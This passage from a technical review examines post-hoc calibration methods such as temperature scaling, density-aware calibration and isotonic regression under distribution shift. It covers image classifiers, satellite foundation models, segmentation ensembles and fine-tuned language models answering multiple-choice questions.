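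Salvador and colleagues found a similar trade-off with pixelation. STS did worse than ordinary temperature scaling on lightly corrupted images and better on heavily corrupted ones. SAC, which chooses a temperature for each batch, avoided most of the loss on light corruption and gained more on heavy corruption. They also state in the same paper that both methods beat all others at every severity, which is hard to reconcile with the STS result on light corruption. Their comparison starts at severity 1, and STS probably does even worse on clean images, because its temperature stays the same while the ideal one is lower. Roschewitz and colleagues found the same trade-off on natural shifts when they added texture photographs.

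### Are one or four parameters too few?

Tomani and colleagues suspect that TS and ETS are too inflexible, and the PTS results support the general idea. For MobileNetV2, the error on clean images was 5.91% with TS (one parameter), 2.94% with ETS (four) and 1.43% with PTS (about 90). For ResNet-50, however, PTS was hardly better than ETS.

Other results don't fit the explanation. TS-IR-P includes a full isotonic regression, so it should be as flexible as IR-P, yet it lost calibration on clean images, as TS-P did. With two classes, TS-IR-P and IR-P would be identical, because temperature scaling keeps the images in the same order of confidence and isotonic regression depends only on that order.

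With more classes, the temperature can reorder the images, because its effect also depends on how the remaining probability is spread. The difference between IR-P and TS-IR-P must come from this reordering, not from the number of parameters.

Zou and colleagues' rerun of the noise method also counts against the explanation, because their noise-fitted spline was more flexible than a single temperature but did slightly worse at severity 1.

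Extra flexibility can make calibration worse if the calibration set contains only clean images. In *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios*, Tomani, Waseda and colleagues found that a ResNet-152 had an average ECE of 7.3% with PTS and 4.5% with temperature scaling, over clean images and five severities of corruption. To test the expressive-power argument directly, one would fit PTS on the noisy pool and measure its error at each severity.

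The number of parameters is therefore at most part of the answer. A calibrator also needs inputs that differ between clean and shifted images, and in the first example above, the logits are identical.

### How much data isotonic regression needs

With few calibration images, ordinary isotonic regression, which fits a separate function for each class, makes many predictions worse. Tomani, Cremers and Buettner repeated their ImageNet experiments with smaller subsets of a 12,500-image calibration set. As the set shrank, MobileNetV2 with isotonic regression lost substantial accuracy and its calibration error rose.

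Isotonic regression's average error over five networks was about 2.5 times that of temperature scaling on the full set, and nearly 10 times on a tenth of the set. IRM's average error stayed within about 25% of temperature scaling's at every set size.

A tenth of the set is 1,250 images for 1,000 classes, so a typical class has about one example. Suppose the network assigns a heron probability of 0.40 to the only calibration image of a heron, and at most 0.35 to every other image. Isotonic regression then fits a function that is 0 up to 0.35 and 1 from 0.40. If the network later assigns a new heron a probability of 0.30, enough to make "heron" the top class, the function changes it to 0 and another class becomes the prediction.

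Calibrating for shift loses little on unchanged data when the calibration set is larger. Tomani and colleagues saw only minor changes in accuracy on ImageNet, whether they fitted isotonic regression on clean or noisy images. The loss may not be as small with only a few hundred labelled scans.

### A different temperature for each image

Tomani, Waseda and colleagues propose density-aware calibration (DAC), which uses information that the logits may lack. It measures how far an image lies from the training examples inside the network and lowers the confidence more as that distance grows. The calibration set contains only clean images.

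The engineer chooses several layers of the network, typically the last layer of each block. At each layer *l*, DAC averages the output over the positions in the image, normalises the resulting list of numbers, and computes its distance to the corresponding lists for the training images. The score *s*ₗ is the distance to the *k*-th nearest training image, with *k* set to 50 for CIFAR-10, for example. A weighted sum of the scores gives the image its own temperature:

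$$S(x) = w_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} w_l\, s_l(x), \qquad p(x) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{z(x)}{S(x)}\right)$$

The engineer fits the weights by minimising the squared difference between the probabilities and the labels. The layer weights can't be negative, so a larger distance never raises the confidence. DAC doesn't change the predicted class. The engineer then fits an ordinary calibrator, such as TS or ETS, on the rescaled logits.

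DAC can solve the example in which every image has a logit gap of 3. If it uses one layer, where clean images score about 0.4 and shifted ones about 0.9, then setting *w*₀ = 0.2 and *w*₁ = 2 gives them the temperatures they need, 1 and 2 respectively.

Learning *w*₁ = 2 without any shifted images is difficult, because the clean images must vary in distance and the more distant ones must need higher temperatures. If images at a distance of 0.3 need a temperature of 0.8 and those at 0.5 need 1.2, a straight line through these points gives a temperature of 2 at a distance of 0.9. DAC assumes that this line continues far beyond the calibration set, although Tomani, Waseda and colleagues say it makes no assumptions about shifted data. If a shift moved images away from the training data without causing more mistakes, DAC would lower the confidence unnecessarily.

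They tested DAC with five calibrators on 12 networks. They calculated ECE separately for each corruption and severity, then averaged the results. The table gives some of these averages in per cent, with clean images included.

| Data and network | No correction | TS | TS with DAC | ETS | ETS with DAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 19.27 | 4.96 | 4.49 | 4.96 | 4.39 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG16 | 34.41 | 11.54 | 6.49 | 11.54 | 6.48 |
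| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-121 | 23.83 | 8.80 | 8.77 | 8.76 | 8.40 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 10.50 | 4.47 | 3.48 | 4.01 | 3.34 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-169 | 13.28 | 6.59 | 4.81 | 6.34 | 3.87 |
| ImageNet, Xception | 30.49 | 8.81 | 8.79 | 8.40 | 7.99 |

DAC lowered the average error in 59 of the 60 combinations, though sometimes by almost nothing. The exception was a CIFAR-100 DenseNet-121 with a neural-network calibrator, where the error rose from 11.0% to 15.0%. Brier scores improved less than ECE. For ResNet-152 with temperature scaling, the Brier score fell only from 0.636 to 0.633.

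DAC did little harm on clean images. For DenseNet-169 with temperature scaling, it lowered the error at severity 5 by 3.2 points and raised it on clean images by less than 0.1 points. In many other cases, the error on clean images also fell. These comparisons all use calibrators fitted on clean images, so they don't show whether DAC does better than fitting on a noisy pool. Roschewitz and colleagues later found mixed effects when they added DAC to other calibrators on natural shifts.

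Information from inside the network seems to matter. DAC gave most of its weight to a few layers, never including the logits layer. A version that measured distances only between logits still helped, but less than the full method. Using every layer wasn't always better than using a selection, possibly because the extra weights overfit.

DAC still shows a milder form of the trade-off. As the calibration set grew, its error fell on clean images but rose at severity 5. Tomani, Waseda and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to clean data. If they are right, collecting more clean images can make a calibrator worse under shift.

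DAC takes little extra computing time. For DenseNet-169, fitting took about 14 minutes, compared with 2.5 for ETS, and each prediction took 37 milliseconds instead of 34. But the engineer has to store features from training images (about 12,800 images for ImageNet) and needs access to the network's layers, while STS and SAC need only the network's outputs.

### How often will the data shift?

If an engineer can't correct each image separately, the best temperature depends on how many shifted images the network will receive. In the example with a logit gap of 3, a temperature of 1 makes confidence match accuracy on clean images but leaves the network 13.5 points overconfident on shifted ones. Raising the temperature to 2 removes that overconfidence but makes the network 13.5 points underconfident on clean images. The table gives the average gap between confidence and accuracy, measured separately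 on clean and shifted images, and the average squared gap.

| Share of shifted images | Gap: *T* = 1 | Gap: *T* = 1.47 | Gap: *T* = 2 | Squared gap: *T* = 1 | Squared gap: *T* = 1.47 | Squared gap: *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 6.8 | 13.5 | 0 | 46 | 182 |
| 10% | 1.4 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 18 | 46 | 164 |
| 25% | 3.4 | 6.8 | 10.1 | 46 | 46 | 137 |
| 50% | 6.8 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 91 | 46 | 91 |
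| 75% | 10.1 | 6.8 | 3.4 | 137 | 46 | 46 |
| 100% | 13.5 | 6.8 | 0 | 182 | 46 | 0 |

The pooled temperature never has a smaller average gap than both of the others. Its only advantage by this measure is a smaller worst case, 6.8 points instead of 13.5. The Brier score penalises the squared gap, which gives large errors more weight. By that measure, the pooled temperature is best when between 25% and 75% of the images are shifted. With log loss, the range is about 22% to 73%.

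An engineer who expects 5% of images to be shifted could use shifted images for 5% of the calibration set instead of half. This gives the lowest average log loss that any single temperature can reach on that mixture. But the temperature is only 1.05, and confidence on the shifted images is still nearly 13 points too high. The noisy pool and the STS pool contain far more damage than this mixture, so a single temperature fitted on either pool suits networks that will often be used on severely shifted data.

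The choice also depends on which kind of error is worse. Suppose a hospital accepts the network's answer when its confidence is at least 0.9 and sends the rest of the scans to a radiologist. Of 1,000 scans, 100 come from a new scanner that causes the shift. With a temperature of 1, the hospital accepts all 1,000 answers, and about 61 are wrong, including 18 from the new scanner. With a temperature of 1.47, the confidence is always 0.885, so the radiologist has to read every scan.

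## Do the findings hold for foundation models and language models?

Most of the networks in the earlier experiments were overconfident, and shift made them more so. Calibrating on damaged images helps such networks because it lowers their confidence. Some recent image models, however, are underconfident on unchanged data, and lowering their confidence can make their calibration worse. Language models fine-tuned to answer multiple-choice questions are overconfident like the older image networks, so simulated shift may help them more than it helps these recent image models.

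### When a model starts underconfident

Suppose a two-class network has a logit gap of 2 on every image, which gives a confidence of 88.1%. It is right on 95.3% of clean images, so its confidence is 7 percentage points too low. A new camera lowers its accuracy to 88.1% without changing the logit gap, so the original confidence becomes correct. The table shows confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points, for four ways of choosing the temperature.

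| Calibration set | Temperature | Confidence | Clean images | New camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0.881 | −7 | 0 |
| clean images | 0.67 | 0.953 | 0 | +7 |
| half clean, half with damage like the camera's | 0.83 | 0.917 | −4 | +4 |
| heavily damaged images, 75% right | 1.82 | 0.750 | −20 | −13 |

Fitting the temperature on clean images raises the network's confidence and leaves it overconfident on the new camera's images. Corrupting the calibration images by the right amount halves the calibration error on the new camera's images. Corrupting them heavily pushes the temperature well above 1, which leaves the network worse calibrated on both kinds of image than it was with no correction.

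MobileNetV2 was probably a real case, because fitting a temperature on clean images worsened its calibration under corruption, and fitting on noise only partly reversed this.

Fitting on damaged images can give a temperature below 1, which raises the network's confidence, if the network is underconfident on those images too. Texture photographs can only push the temperature up, but they still helped the fine-tuned foundation models that Roschewitz and colleagues tested, so underconfidence is evidently not a problem for every large pretrained model. An engineer can check for it by seeing whether mean confidence is lower than accuracy on the clean calibration set.

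### Underconfidence in recent image models

*Beyond Overconfidence* compared three recent image models (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older ones (ResNet-50, ViT and Swin Transformer). It used a tenth of ImageNet's validation images, unaltered, for calibration and tested on the remaining images, corrupted versions of them, and two collections of new photographs.

The recent models were more accurate on ordinary ImageNet images but underconfident. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for ViT. Temperature scaling corrected this, lowering ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016 and ViT's to 0.021.

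As corruption became more severe, the older models' uncorrected ECE rose, but the recent models' fell. Corruption lowers accuracy more than confidence in both groups. If a model's confidence is too low, this at first brings confidence and accuracy closer together. On ImageNet-V2, a mild natural shift, the recent models' ECE was also lower than on ImageNet, by 0.022 to 0.037, while the older models' was 0.016 to 0.051 higher.

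A temperature fitted on clean images removes the underconfidence that would have offset the effect of the shift. For the recent models, calibrators fitted on clean images helped at severities 1 and 2, and the benefit then shrank. For EVA, all four calibrators did worse than no correction at severities 4 and 5, where temperature scaling raised ECE by 0.018 and 0.034 respectively. The calibrators also raised EVA's error on ImageNet-V2, even though that shift is mild.

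For ConvNeXt, by contrast, the calibrators lowered calibration error on ImageNet-V2 but raised it on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Without correction, ConvNeXt remained underconfident even under severe shift, so any temperature above 1 would have made its calibration worse on those images. The temperature fitted to clean data was too far below 1.

For an old, overconfident network, a temperature fitted on clean images is above 1, so it removes part of the overconfidence that appears under shift. An underconfident network gets a temperature below 1, which adds to that overconfidence. Fitting on damaged images could therefore improve more on fitting on clean ones, but leaving the network uncorrected also becomes a much stronger alternative. *Beyond Overconfidence* fits every calibrator on clean images, so it can't show whether fitting on damaged images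 would do better than no correction.

It is also unclear why the recent models are underconfident. They differ from the older ones in architecture, training data, augmentation and regularisation, and the study did not vary these separately. Pretraining on a larger image collection isn't enough to explain it, because ViT was also pretrained on one.

Further training can remove the pattern. The researchers adapted four of the architectures to medical images, including about 10,000 photographs of skin lesions, and applied 15 kinds of corruption to the skin images. ECE rose with the error rate for every architecture, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. An engineer who fine-tunes a pretrained model should measure its calibration again, since its behaviour on ImageNet may not carry over.

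### Satellite images under cloud

Lehmann and colleagues tested foundation models, which developers train on very large data sets and then adapt to many tasks. Of the 16 encoders (networks that turn an image into a list of features), eight were trained on satellite or aerial images, seven were trained on ordinary photographs, and one was a baseline with random filters. The researchers left each encoder's weights unchanged and trained a linear classifier on its features.

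They fitted a temperature on 400 clean images from each of four data sets, then added simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images. At the third of five cloud severities, average accuracy fell from 84% to 34%. Temperature scaling raised the ECE from 0.400 to 0.403 for encoders trained on satellite or aerial images, and from 0.241 to 0.251 for those trained on ordinary photographs.

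A likely reason for the small effect is that there was little to correct on clean images. The first group's average ECE on them was only 0.034, so many of the fitted temperatures were probably close to 1. A temperature close to 1 hardly changes confidence, whether the images are clean or cloudy.

ECE changed more for some individual encoders than it did on average. At the same cloud severity, temperature scaling lowered the ECE of a ResNet-50 by 0.025 but raised that of a small Swin Transformer by 0.069. Before scaling, the Swin Transformer had the lowest ECE of all the encoders at this severity, 0.09. Fitting the temperature on clean data probably raised its confidence, as it did for EVA.

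Lehmann and colleagues conclude that the methods they tried cannot really repair calibration under shift after training. Their conclusion is convincing for a temperature fitted on clean images, but they did not test calibration data that contain shift. They fitted on clean images because corrupted ones aren't normally available before deployment. However, they made the clouds with software, and an engineer could use the same software to add clouds to the 400 calibration images.

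The three kinds of damage would also suit a test on unseen shifts because they affect images differently. Cloud hides parts of the scene, motion blur smears it, and sensor noise changes individual pixels. A researcher could fit a temperature on images with two kinds of damage and test it on images with the third. An ECE of 0.40 leaves plenty of room for improvement.

SAC chooses a temperature by mean confidence, which could be difficult with the satellite encoders. If their accuracy at the third cloud severity was near the overall average of 34%, their mean confidence was still roughly 0.7, down from about 0.85 on clean images. SAC would pick a suitable temperature only if its simulated damage also lowered confidence a little and accuracy a lot.

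Better calibration would also not make the confidence scores useful for every purpose. Lehmann and colleagues simulated a system that sets aside the 10% of predictions with the lowest confidence. On clean images, this raised the accuracy of the remaining predictions, but under severe shift the gain shrank to about zero. A higher temperature could lower the average confidence to match the encoders' average accuracy of 15% under the heaviest cloud, but it would do little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

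The study also tested a Gaussian process as the classifier on top of the encoders, which represents uncertainty about its own fit. This roughly halved ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images, from about 0.036 to 0.108. The trade-off between shifted and unchanged data is therefore not specific to post-hoc calibrators.

### Labelling every pixel

A segmentation network assigns each pixel a class, such as "road" or "pedestrian", and a confidence. Kirscher, Kahl and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation*, tested calibrators on ensembles of five such networks. These were conventional networks trained for each task, not foundation models.

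They fitted the calibrators on 50 clean street scenes from Cityscapes, a collection of photographs taken from cars, with 20 classes. The test scenes had noise, blur, increased brightness, JPEG compression or fog, at a mild or strong setting. The table gives results for averaged probabilities. Dice measures how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones, and a perfect match scores 100%.

| Test images | ECE: no correction | ECE: TS | ECE: matrix scaling | Dice: no correction or TS | Dice: matrix scaling |
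|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean | 0.044 | 0.011 | 0.033 | 78.1% | 64.8% |
| mild corruption | 0.046 | 0.039 | 0.036 | 77.2% | 66.6% |
| strong corruption | 0.087 | 0.062 | 0.079 | 68.2% | 56.9% |

Temperature scaling removed 75% of the error on clean images but only 15% under mild corruption and 29% under strong. Unlike EVA, the ensemble gained from a temperature fitted on clean images even under strong corruption. This suggests that it was overconfident before scaling, like the older image classifiers.

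Matrix scaling, the more flexible calibrator, did much more damage. Applied here to the logarithms of the averaged probabilities, it fits 420 parameters for 20 classes and can change the predicted class. Under strong corruption, it changed the predicted class of 8.5% of the pixels and lowered the Dice score by 11 points. IR-P carries the same risk, so anyone who uses it for segmentation should check the predicted regions as well as the ECE.

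Another problem is that adding the same number to every logit can change the output of matrix scaling applied to raw logits, even though it leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Kirscher and colleagues found that this common offset varied considerably within a single image. For ensembles that average logits, matrix scaling on the raw logits gave an ECE of 0.110 under strong corruption. Using log probabilities instead, which removes the offset, gave 0.082.

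Energy-based scaling is designed to use the offset as a sign that an image is unfamiliar. Kirscher and colleagues accept that the offset may be useful, but argue that a calibrator shouldn't depend on it unless the designer has modelled it explicitly. The offset doesn't affect temperature scaling, which depends only on differences between logits.

As in the other studies, the calibrators were fitted only on clean images. But fitting them on corrupted street scenes would be easy, since all five kinds of corruption leave every pixel's label unchanged.

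### What counts as a shift for a language model?

A language model that answers multiple-choice questions can work much like an image classifier. It assigns a probability to each option's letter, and the highest probability is its confidence. Calibration is harder to define for free text, where many sentences can express the same answer.

The shift may be in subject (law instead of chemistry), format (five options instead of four) or wording (questions full of typing errors). Several of these often change together when someone uses a model for a new task.

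To create a text counterpart to a noisy image set, an engineer could paraphrase the calibration questions, misspell some words, shuffle the answer options or add irrelevant sentences. The engineer could also use questions from several existing tasks, much as Yu and colleagues used labelled images from several domains.

Keeping the labels correct takes more care with text than with images, where noise can make an object unrecognisable but doesn't change what it is. Shuffling the options changes which letter is right, and a careless paraphrase can change the correct answer. For example, deleting "not" from "Which of these is not a mammal?" makes the old label wrong, so the calibrator will treat a good answer as a mistake.

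### Fine-tuned language models on unseen tasks

In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured how well calibration carries over between question sets. They fine-tuned the language model Llama3-8B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, then tested it on three other sets: ARC-Challenge, which has harder questions of the same kind; SciQ, which has other science questions; and CommonsenseQA, which asks about everyday situations and has five options instead of four.

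Their own method, EUA-Cal, keeps a copy of the model from the start of fine-tuning or shortly afterwards. It penalises the model for moving away from the copy's probabilities and adds a second penalty based on the copy's internal features. It uses an early copy because fine-tuning tends to make language models overconfident. On SciQ, for example, further fine-tuning of Llama3-8B raised accuracy only from 93.0% to 93.4% but raised ECE from 2.8% to 6.3%.

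The table shows ECE in per cent after fine-tuning on ARC-Easy. The two evidential methods train the model to estimate how much evidence supports each answer. The second also limits how much information the model's features carry.

| Training method | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | SciQ | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard | 6.5 | 18.3 | 6.7 | 25.4 |
| label smoothing | 3.8 | 18.7 | 5.0 | 21.8 |
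| focal loss | 4.3 | 16.3 | 5.5 | 19.5 |
| evidential | 2.6 | 13.3 | 2.3 | 18.4 |
| evidential, limited information | 2.5 | 11.1 | 3.2 | 16.1 |
| EUA-Cal | 1.7 | 9.3 | 2.5 | 12.5 |

Good calibration on ARC-Easy carried over to SciQ but much less to the two harder sets, ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA. Label smoothing cut calibration error on ARC-Easy by about two fifths but slightly raised it on ARC-Challenge. EUA-Cal had the lowest error on both harder sets, though its error on CommonsenseQA was still more than seven times its error on ARC-Easy. EUA-Cal also lowered accuracy on ARC-Challenge from 79.8% to 77.6%.

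With standard training, the model's confidence hardly changed between tasks, so it contains little information about this shift. Accuracy was 92.8% on ARC-Easy and 72.1% on CommonsenseQA. If the model was overconfident at nearly every confidence level, its mean confidence was about equal to accuracy plus ECE, or about 99% on ARC-Easy and 97% on CommonsenseQA. On that assumption, mean confidence fell by only about 2 points while accuracy fell by 21.

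A correction fitted on ARC-Easy would have to lower mean confidence by about 6.5 points. The same reduction would be almost exactly right for SciQ, but would leave the model about 12 points overconfident on ARC-Challenge and 19 on CommonsenseQA. Temperature scaling would probably do somewhat better than this uniform reduction, because it lowers confidence more on answers the model is less sure of. Xie and colleagues did not test it or any other post-hoc calibrator, because they compared only methods that change how the model is trained.

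Two methods from 2024 do correct language models' confidence after training. Thermometer, by Shen and colleagues, trains a small additional model on several labelled tasks to predict a temperature for a new task from unlabelled questions. Li and colleagues' few-shot recalibration predicts how confidence relates to accuracy on a new kind of question from a few unlabelled examples. Like SAC, both methods need examples of the new task, and they learn from differences between real questions instead of artificial changes to them. So neither these methods nor EUA-Cal can show whether a calibrator fitted on paraphrased or misspelled questions would work on an unseen task.

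### How a test on language models could work

The question sets that Xie and colleagues used would allow a direct test. A researcher could perturb ARC-Easy's 570 validation questions, fit a temperature on the perturbed questions, and measure calibration on the other three sets.

Copying the noise method's ten accuracy targets would probably be a mistake. With four options, chance accuracy is 25%, so the targets would run from 25% to about 93% and average 59%. The fine-tuned model's accuracy was above that average on all three unseen sets, ranging from 72% to 92%. A single temperature fitted on data noised to these targets could easily lower confidence too much.

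ACE builds a hard set by keeping the mistakes and discarding most right answers. This seems well suited to ARC-Challenge, where the questions are harder but the format is the same. However, it would also leave too few examples. A model that gets about 7% of ARC-Easy wrong makes only about 40 mistakes on 570 questions, and adding one right answer for every ten mistakes gives a set of about 45. Perturbed or mixed-task questions would provide more mistakes to learn from.

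The results for each question set should be kept separate, because a temperature high enough for CommonsenseQA could leave the model underconfident on SciQ, where it answers more than 90% of questions correctly.
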